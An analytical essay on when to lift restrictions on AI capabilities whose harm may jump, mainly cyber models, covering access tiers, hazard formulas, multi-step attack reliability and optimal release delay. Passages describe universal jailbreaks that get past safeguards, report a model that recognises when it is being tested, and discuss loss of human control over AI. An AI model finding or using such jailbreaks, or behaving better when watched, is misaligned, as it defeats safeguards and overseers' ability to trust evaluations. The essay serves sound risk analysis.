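# When to lift restrictions on powerful AI capabilities whose harm may rise suddenly

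## What is decided when an AI capability is released in stages

In a staged deployment, a developer releases an AI capability in steps. At each step it admits more users, switches on more functions or allows freer access, and it can watch how people use the capability before deciding whether to continue. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing successively larger versions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders models for finding software flaws and withheld those models from the general public. A restriction is any limit on who may use a capability or what they may do with it. Developers set most restrictions, but governments can also impose them, as the United States did in June 2026.

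A pause in development differs from a staged release because it halts the work that would produce a capability, so while it lasts neither attackers nor defenders can get the capability from that developer. Staged release starts later, when the model already runs on the developer's machines. Staff can use it, and thieves can try to copy its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its economic analysis starts with a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both protection and attack, unlike models of a research race, in which the players choose how open to be while they are still building. A permanent ban never opens access, so it gives up the benefits for good. Whoever imposes it must guard against theft, leaks and rival products indefinitely, whereas each stage's restrictions have to hold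 only until the next stage.

A model that finds flaws in software can give a maintainer a list of weaknesses to repair and an intruder a list of ways into the same code. Landolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic analysis of release timing, that the defender then has to build and test a patch, while the attacker need only turn the flaw into a weapon. Anthropic faced this imbalance with Claude Mythos Preview. The company's reason for holding the model back was to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the model on 7 April, the day it was announced. Under *Project Glasswing*, the company opened the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

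### The four parts of the decision

Whoever releases such a model settles four things: which capability to open, to which users, through which form of access, and on what date.

A developer can release some of a model's capabilities while withholding others, and can set different limits for different users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products released in June 2026 and built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. The separation depends largely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for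 any earlier launch. This kind of caution also hinders some of the people the release should help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models.

A developer can select users by identity, employer or purpose. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies the identity of people doing sensitive security work and keeps an invitation-only track for those who need the most permissive tools. OpenAI later described scaling the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. A developer can also give different groups of users different capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one tier of approved defenders that gets general-purpose models with safeguards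 adjusted for defensive work, and another that gets models trained specially to research vulnerabilities and test whether they can be exploited.

Access may open on a set date or once a condition is met, such as the repair of a given share of known flaws. It need not open to everyone at the same time. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to selected customers in one access tier and planned to admit the rest of that tier over the following weeks.

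That leaves the form of access, on which the developer's later freedom mostly depends.

| Form of access | What outsiders hold | What the developer can still do | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Record, limit or stop all use | All access |
| Selected partners, through a hosted service | The model's answers, under an agreement | Vet partners, monitor use, change functions | Access, but not what partners have learned |
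| Hosted public access | The model's answers, through a website or programming interface | Monitor and filter requests, limit their number, close accounts | Access, but not what users have learned or made |
| Open weights | A complete copy of the model | Publish advice and newer versions | No copy that someone has already downloaded |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a finer scale, with six levels from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists six levels, and counts separately the right to fine-tune a hosted model. Fine-tuning a hosted model means training it further on one's own data without holding the weights. This affects risk because users can change what the model does, though the developer can still inspect the changes they propose.

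### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues for the hosted forms of release in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, the developer keeps the AI system and lets people use it remotely, under controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when and how. Some are built into the software, such as output filters, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building a copy that lacks the use controls. Without this second type, use controls do little, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

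The argument rests on software, such as a file of model weights, being both information and, on the right computer, a tool. A developer that can only choose which information to publish cannot give users enough for the good uses without also giving them enough for the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot by Microsoft researchers that often gave offensive replies. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not use the model at all unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane also classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure. Its smaller versions wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else.

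A developer that hosts a model can allow some requests and refuse others. When OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, it sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would judge case by case. It could watch for breaches, cut off the users responsible and change the rules later. Similarly, the developer of the flaw-finding model can let a bank scan its own systems now and decide later whether to permit the writing of test attacks.

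This leaves a company with something to sell deciding who gets access to which capabilities. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and doubts that spreading a technology spreads power. If everyone could get handcuffs, for example, the police would still hold the power to make arrests. The comparison fits surveillance software better than it fits tools for finding software flaws. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program needs such a tool but no legal authority to repair the program, and under a closed release she must wait for the vendor to decide privately whether to give her access.

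### Which steps the developer can reverse

Hosted access is easy to withdraw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control order on 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It quickly disabled both models for all its customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer can withdraw access from one group alone only if it can check who belongs to that group.

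Closing the service does not undo what people did while it was open. Flaws they found with the model stay known, and attack programs it helped write still run without it. Someone who has collected enough of the model's answers can train another model on them, which is one reason developers limit the number of requests. The benefits also persist, since patches the model suggested continue to protect users.

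Publishing a model's weights is the main case of an irreversible release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so the admission comes partly from a company with an interest in openness. After publication, the developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. Fixes reach only those who choose to install them, and one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered model to many others. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should take warning signs in capability tests seriously sooner for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They add that the largest models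 take so much computing power and skill to run and alter that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

They also give reasons why a defender may want a model's weights rather than hosted access. With a copy, a hospital or ministry can examine its own code without sending it to a foreign company, researchers can study the model's inner workings, and security teams can adapt the model to their own systems. The developer can provide some of these benefits earlier by giving copies to selected partners, but a partner can pass the copy on. Licence keys that expire give the developer some control over these copies, but Shevlane judged them likely to be less secure than hosting, and they do not let the developer see how the recipient uses the model.

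### Exposure, hazard and severity

Exposure is how much a capability is used at a given time, including how many people or automated agents use it and what functions and permissions they have. A hundred testers who may scan only their own code create less exposure than a hundred who may direct the model at any system on the internet. Hazard is the expected rate of harmful events, given that none has yet ended the process. Severity is the harm one event does.

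On the simplest account, expected harm over a period is the sum over time of exposure multiplied by the harm rate per unit of exposure:

H = ∫₀ᵀ E(t) · r(t) dt, where r(t) = p(t) · s(t)

E(t) is exposure at time t, p(t) is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure per unit of time, and s(t) is the average severity of those events. The hazard is E(t) · p(t). The formula treats events as repeatable, which suits fraud and most break-ins. If a single event could end the process, each moment's term must also be multiplied by the probability that no such event has happened yet, which is exp(−∫₀ᵗ E(u) · p(u) du).

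Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand vetted people use the flaw-finding model, that one harmful event occurs per 100,000 user-months, and that an average event costs $2 million. Expected harm is $20,000 a month. If the developer opens the model to a million people and the rate stays the same, expected harm rises to $20 million a month. But the public includes people whom the vetting kept out. If the rate across all million users is one event per 20,000 user-months, expected harm is $100 million a month. That is five thousand times the original harm from a thousand times as many users, and the conduct of the first thousand may have given no sign that the rate would rise.

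Some exposure also reduces harm. When a maintainer uses the model to repair a widely used program, everyone else's use becomes less harmful on average, because attackers have less to exploit. Commey models this by making harm depend on the capability gap between attackers and defenders, and grow more than proportionally as that gap widens. A count of users can therefore mislead unless it separates defenders from attackers.

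### Opening early and opening late

Against the harm stand the benefits that people forgo while access is closed. Commey puts both into one expression for the social value of a release policy:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · [b(t) − D(t)] dt − I

b(t) is the flow of benefits and D(t) the flow of expected harm, which on the simple account is E(t) · r(t). The discount rate ρ gives later gains and losses less weight. I is a one-time loss for what nobody can take back. In the baseline, Commey gives I a positive value for open weights and sets it to zero for controlled access, but acknowledges that a hosted service can also suffer lasting losses, for instance if intruders compromise the provider. The user has to supply a value for how bad a catastrophe would be, and the ranking of policies can depend on it.

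Suppose in the invented case that public access would bring extra benefits of $60 million a month. If the harm rate stays as it was among the vetted users, opening access gains about $40 million a month, and each month of delay forgoes that gain. If the rate is the higher one, opening access loses about $40 million a month. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected gain is about zero. A developer that hosts the model can then open access, watch for harm, and close access again if harm appears, which limits the loss to a month or two. If the developer has published the weights, the loss continues for as long as the copies remain useful. The gain from keeping the choice to close access is called option value.

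Opening access early risks a sudden harm increase, a jump in expected harm that is large compared with the preceding change in capability or exposure. Opening it late forgoes benefits and may not improve safety, because attackers may meanwhile find a substitute, such as a rival's model, stolen weights or a system of their own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during the restricted release of Mythos Preview. But within six months of that release, Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, so they have a reason to present the delay as useful. Their count covers flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written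 a patch and users have installed it.

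## How harm can rise suddenly

In November 2026, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The hazard may have jumped that month, or it may have been growing fast but smoothly, since a count that starts at one and doubles every month reaches 64 in the seventh month, compared with 63 for the first six combined. Victims may also have been slow to notice attacks that began earlier. Reports may also have risen because a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which came to light at the end of that month, prompted other organisations to look harder.

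The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If harm is growing smoothly, a developer can extrapolate from month to month and stop widening access before harm reaches a level it will not accept. Extrapolation fails if harm jumps. If the harm began before the latest step but was discovered afterwards, reversing that step will not remove it. Investigators can identify late detection by dating each attack from when it began. Frequent measurement helps distinguish a jump from steep but smooth growth.

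Even frequent measurement can leave it unclear whether a jump in capability is an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does not settle which kind of jump this was, partly because the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure how far ahead it was.

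A true jump in harm can occur when a harmful task has many steps in a row, when access reaches a rare user, when attackers finish learning to use a tool, or when a safeguard fails for everyone at once. Capability tests and small releases give very different amounts of warning in these four cases. Harm can also climb steeply when it spreads from system to system.

### Tasks with many steps in a row

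Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps, and an intruder who fails at one of them may get nothing. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. For 32 steps:

| Reliability per step | Average steps finished before the first failure | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance of finishing with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
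| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 99% |

A model whose success rate at each step rises from 90% to 98% fails a fifth as often per step and finishes the task fifteen times as often. The last column assumes that the model notices a failure and can try again without penalty. Users can therefore make a model they already have finish the task far more often by giving it more computing time or better software.

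AISI's test "The Last Ones" has this structure. It simulates a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, that later version completed a second simulated network where the earlier one had got stuck. This jump occurred between two versions of the same model, without a new release.

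Mythos Preview's lead was much smaller on short, separate tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that the model completed more than 85% of apprentice-level challenges, about as many as other leading models. Its lead was larger on long sequences, as the calculation would predict.

The calculation fits the results only loosely. If all steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean finishing about one run in five, but it finished none of its ten. Mythos Preview's average of 22 would mean finishing nearly half, but it finished three of ten. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but both models finished fewer than predicted, which suggests that some steps were much harder than others and that runs tended to stop there. A model that learns to get past such a bottleneck can go from never finishing to finishing almost every time.

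AISI's results of December 2026 look more like the removal of a bottleneck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had earlier reported it as the best performer on the 32-step network. Its successors solved the new network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

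Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one test but roughly doubled on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on a set of complete attack scenarios, and from 17% to 39% on hard challenges involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Around 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether abrupt gains in language models were real or came from metrics that gave no credit for partly correct answers. Both sides can be right, as the table shows, because reliability per step can rise smoothly while the chance of completing every step jumps. For a decision about release, the all-or-nothing score is closer to harm, because a victim's loss usually depends on whether the attack succeeds, but the partial score gives earlier warning. When the count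 of completed attacks was still zero, Opus 4.6's 16 steps were a sign that a full takeover might be near. A small release would have given no such sign, because users who cannot finish an attack cause no incidents. But AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is a reason not to rely on anyone's estimate of how near the threshold is.

Results on a simulated network also don't translate directly into real-world harm. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the model can retry in ways that a watched network would not allow. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in. Zero Energy did run automated protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was responding to the attack, that the testers had switched off the models'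 safeguards, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its figures "a floor, not a ceiling". The tests are good evidence of what a determined user could do to a poorly watched network, but they don't measure how many people will try.

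### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for a workflow with potential for misuse. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, the study's main endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

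The trial had little power to find a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Effects above that range are therefore improbable for these models and users.

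The partial results are more suggestive. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. The many-steps calculation predicts this combination of more progress and no more completions for a group still short of a threshold. But a lasting bottleneck in manual skill that better advice would not remove would produce the same pattern, and the trial cannot tell which explanation is right. It does show that high scores on written biology tests overstated how much those models helped untrained people in the lab. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It did not include trained biologists, and the models that developers were deciding about in late 2026 were more than a year newer than those tested.

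### Rare users with motive and skill

Most users of a powerful model do not want to harm anyone, and most of those who do would not know how. If one person in a million has both the motive and the skill to cause a disaster with the model, a pilot with a thousand users has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and a public release to five million users has a 99% chance. A disaster after the release would look sudden to the developer. But if the pilot users were a random sample of the public, expected harm grew only in proportion to the number of users, and a developer who knew the one-in-a-million figure could have calculated it in advance.

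Expected harm jumps when access widens beyond the pilot if the developer's vetting had kept dangerous users out of it. It also jumps when a model lowers the skill that an attack requires, because the number of people who qualify rises steeply as the requirement falls. If skill follows a bell curve, lowering the requirement from four standard deviations above the average to three multiplies that number by about 43. Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in an open letter in April 2026 that the most serious cyberattacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was now shifting. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, is a minister's judgement and includes no count of attackers.

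A pilot without incidents is weak evidence about people it was unlikely to include. Capability tests help more if they estimate how much skill a user still needs, as the biology trial did for novices. Developers can also try to forecast rare failures of the model itself. A model may answer safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test request triggers the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to far larger numbers of requests.

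*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines the errors of this method. The forecast is usually too high, which is the safer error, but it can be too low when the test requests miss a rare kind of failure that occurs in real use. Developers most need to know about this second case, because an attacker with unusual skill is likely to make requests that the testers did not think of.

### The time attackers need to learn

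Harm can come months after a model's release, because a criminal group that gets access to the model must still find out what it is good for, connect it to other tools and learn to correct the model's mistakes. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes the attackers' software, which links AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that a model can plan an attack, examine the result and adapt its next attempt. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the NCSC judged that the tools gave the attackers no capability that ordinary attackers lacked.

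A learning delay would explain this well, because somebody first had to build the linking software. However, the NCSC did not trace the rise to any one release, and developers were releasing stronger models in the same months. Criminals had also been experimenting for some time. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which they had probably found or exploited with AI help. Practice and better models may both have contributed to the growth in attacks, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

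A staged release can fail when attackers take longer to learn to use a model than the developer waits between stages. If attackers need nine months and the developer reviews each stage after three, it will open two more stages before the harm from the first appears. Attackers begin to learn only when they get the model or a substitute, so a stage limited to vetted defenders does not start the nine months. A developer who shares a model only with trusted partners for a year and sees no misuse therefore has no evidence of how quickly criminals would master it.

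Capability tests do better here, provided testers put in as much effort as an experienced attacker eventually will. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for each run on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. Such tests can show months ahead how much harm skilled use could do, but not when that harm might occur. Even the amount of practice people need is hard to guess. In the biology trial, participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

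### A safeguard that fails for everyone at once

Suppose a hosted model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests. Someone then finds a universal jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguards on almost any subject, and posts it online. The number of harmful requests that succeed can rise a hundredfold in a day, even though the model and its users are the same.

Such weaknesses are common. In December 2025, AISI reviewed two years of its tests and reported that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is progress against casual users, but several hours is little work for a group that can then share the method with thousands of people.

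Developers often publish only an average refusal rate. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempted jailbreaks for cyber misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse could be scattered lucky attempts, or could come from one method that works nearly every time. Only a reliable method would make harm rise suddenly. To have warning of that, a developer needs to know how long a capable team takes to find such a method, as well as how often single attempts succeed.

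Improvements of this kind do not always carry over to the next model. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account and argues that the adjustment solved only part of the problem. OpenAI also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

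Small releases to trusted partners are a poor test of safeguards, because the partners often work with fewer restrictions and have little reason to attack the ones that remain. A developer would learn more by offering outsiders a reward for breaking the public version's safeguards before its release.

### Whether most releases are too small to matter

A serious objection to staged release is that most new models are only slightly more capable than models already in use, so staging smooths out only a small increase. On this view, staging adds almost nothing if the developer also tests for dangerous capabilities, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse. Those who hold this view make an exception for the range of capability in which even a small advance could make a catastrophe possible. One reply is that the objection holds for a model that does little more than its predecessors,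 but only if broader testing would not find unpatched weaknesses, and that publishing a model's weights should be considered separately.

The premise was reasonable when releases came in small steps, but it has held up badly for cyber capabilities in 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above AISI's trend, and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Whether an advance looks small also depends on what is measured. An increase in reliability per step from 95% to 98% sounds minor, but it raises the chance of finishing 32 steps from 19% to 52%.

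Harm can also jump without any advance in capability. A new model that is no more capable than the last can have weaker safeguards, as OpenAI found, and an unchanged model can reach new users or face more experienced attackers. Good monitoring would reduce these dangers, but the objection depends on developers already doing it well.

In cybersecurity, the exception now covers the leading models. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on its own scale, so even a modest improvement falls in the range where staging matters even under the objection. The case is less clear for biology, because OpenAI rates the same models one level lower and the best trial on novices used much older ones.

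The objection remains strong for models behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from November 2025. A developer releasing a similarly capable model would gain little by admitting users in stages, because anyone it turned away could download GLM-5.2 instead.

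## When delay prevents harm and when it only postpones it

A developer that fears a sudden increase in harm can keep its model closed for another year. Whether the delay prevents harm depends on what changes before the model opens. Suppose that opening the flaw-finding model would set off one wave of break-ins costing $100 million, as intruders use it against every system with old flaws. If companies repair nothing during the year, the wave still costs $100 million when it comes, and the delay has only postponed the harm. If companies repair half the flaws and losses fall in proportion, the delay has prevented $50 million of harm.

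Other harm, such as fraud, recurs for as long as people use the model. Delay lowers this harm per unit of benefit only if protection improves in the meantime. In the invented case from the first section, public access brings $60 million of benefits a month and, at the lower harm rate, $20 million of harm. Closing the model for a year avoids $240 million of harm and forgoes $720 million of benefits. Once the model opens, people still suffer one dollar of harm for every three of benefit. At the higher rate, $100 million of harm a month, a year's delay yields a net gain of $480 million. But if nothing improves, each further year would gain the same amount, so the calculation supports a ban rather than a delay.

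A one-year delay removes a year of use if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. If people will instead use the model for three years after restrictions are lifted, whenever that happens, the delay only postpones those three years, along with their harm and benefits. A developer may also wait to learn how dangerous the model is, which can justify a delay even while protection is not improving.

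### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given capability level. Step risk comes from moving to a new level, and people incur it once, however long they waited. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as an example of step risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) notes that another philosopher, Toby Ord, calls step risk "transition risk".

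A release usually carries both step risk and state risk. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker who was waiting for them gets the model on the same day, which is the step risk. The state risk is that each later month of use brings further attacks. Waiting also carries state risk, because criminals keep attacking unrepaired systems with the tools they already have.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the distinction to ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction more likely. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk is then

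∫ δ(A) · (dA/dt)⁻¹ dA

The second factor is the time spent at each level. A society that moves through a dangerous range twice as fast faces half the risk there, and one that slows down faces more. Step risk can be modeled as a series of experiments, each with its own chance of disaster. If that chance doesn't depend on how many experiments run at once, changing when they run doesn't affect the overall probability of catastrophe, which falls only if an experiment is skipped.

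Neither result gives a reason to delay, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also construct a case that does. They multiply the hazard by a protective factor, (1 + t)⁻², which falls over time at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total increases without limit and catastrophe is certain. The slower path is safer because technology grows slowly enough for the protective factor to keep the total hazard finite.

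Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard this case as the exception. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, because new technology brings solutions and wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* replied that speeding up may not be worthwhile if risk is low now and will peak at a high level. In the simplest model, the height of the peak makes no difference, since society must pass through it eventually. The commenter's objection is reasonable if society can stop before the peak or lower it while waiting.

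Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. A developer deciding about one model, however, can hold it back while others continue to repair software and improve detection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

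### The best length of a delay

Suppose that the expected loss from releasing a model today is 100, that protection halves this loss every six months, and that each month of waiting costs 4 in forgone benefits and continuing attacks. The total cost of releasing after t months is

L(t) = 100 · 2^(−t/6) + 4t

| Delay in months | Expected loss on release | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
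| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 24 | 74 |
| 9.2 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 71.3 |
| 12 | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| 24 | 6.3 | 96 | 102.3 |

At first, delay reduces the expected loss by about 11.6 a month, far more than the 4 a month lost by waiting. The reduction shrinks as the expected loss shrinks, and after about 9.2 months it equals 4. The developer should release at that point, even though a third of the original expected loss remains, because each further month of delay loses more than it saves. Waiting two years would leave people slightly worse off than releasing at once.

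The total changes little between six and twelve months, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact best date. The rate at which protection improves matters much more. If protection took twelve months to halve the loss, the best delay would fall to about 6.4 months, and if it took longer than about 17 months, immediate release would be best. Faster improvement also shortens the best delay, to about 7.6 months if the loss halves every three months, because most of the reduction in loss then happens early.

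If protection does not improve, the expected loss stays at 100 and each month of delay adds 4 to the total. A developer that waits 9.2 months because it wrongly believes others are repairing their systems ends with a total of about 137. That is 37 more than if it had not waited, whereas waiting would have reduced the total by 29 if the belief had been correct.

For recurring harm, the rule is to lift restrictions once a month of use does more good than harm. At the higher harm rate in the invented case, monthly harm falls below monthly benefits after about 4.4 months if protection halves the harm every six months, whether or not the model is open. A delay of that length avoids the months in which use would have done more harm than good.

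### When nobody knows how fast protection improves

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around that unknown rate. Gan, an economist, considers a laboratory that is still developing stronger AI and divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. This is a model of pacing development, so its numbers do not carry over to the release of an existing model, but it separates prevented from postponed harm very clearly. The hazard at any moment is

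λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the leading model, h(F) is the state risk per month at that level, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down every later hazard. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard at a given capability and speed. If the laboratory slows down and learns nothing, it spends more months at each level, which adds state risk. The step risk is unchanged because the total capability gained is the same.

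Gan then calculates the value of a short pause, assuming development afterwards follows the same path as before. A month's pause saves m · A − w, where m is the proportion by which a month's research cuts later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during the pause. The release example follows the same rule, with m at about 11.6%, A equal to the expected loss at the time, and w equal to 4. In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause is worthwhile at the start of the 18-month development period but no longer is by month 16, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

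In the scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's learn-first policy, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follows the original development schedule twelve months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. Gan calls this level the productivity bound, the lowest at which the policy still keeps monthly risk under a set limit. Customers get nothing until development ends in month 30. They lose all the value of the first two years of service, and 13% of the value over five years.

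If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes catastrophe more likely. Gan tests a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety work, which stretches development from 18 to 30 months. When safety research is unproductive, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule, which makes researchers use older models to develop new ones, raises it by 16.8 points because it adds time late in development, when each month is most dangerous.

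The contrast between 75% and 8% rests on judgements about development, not on measured outcomes of releases. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The productivity of safety research is also inferred from a judgement. The AI Futures Project supposed that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause and calculates that, to achieve the cut, a month of research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes that a year's delay works well, so its results are not independent evidence that it does.

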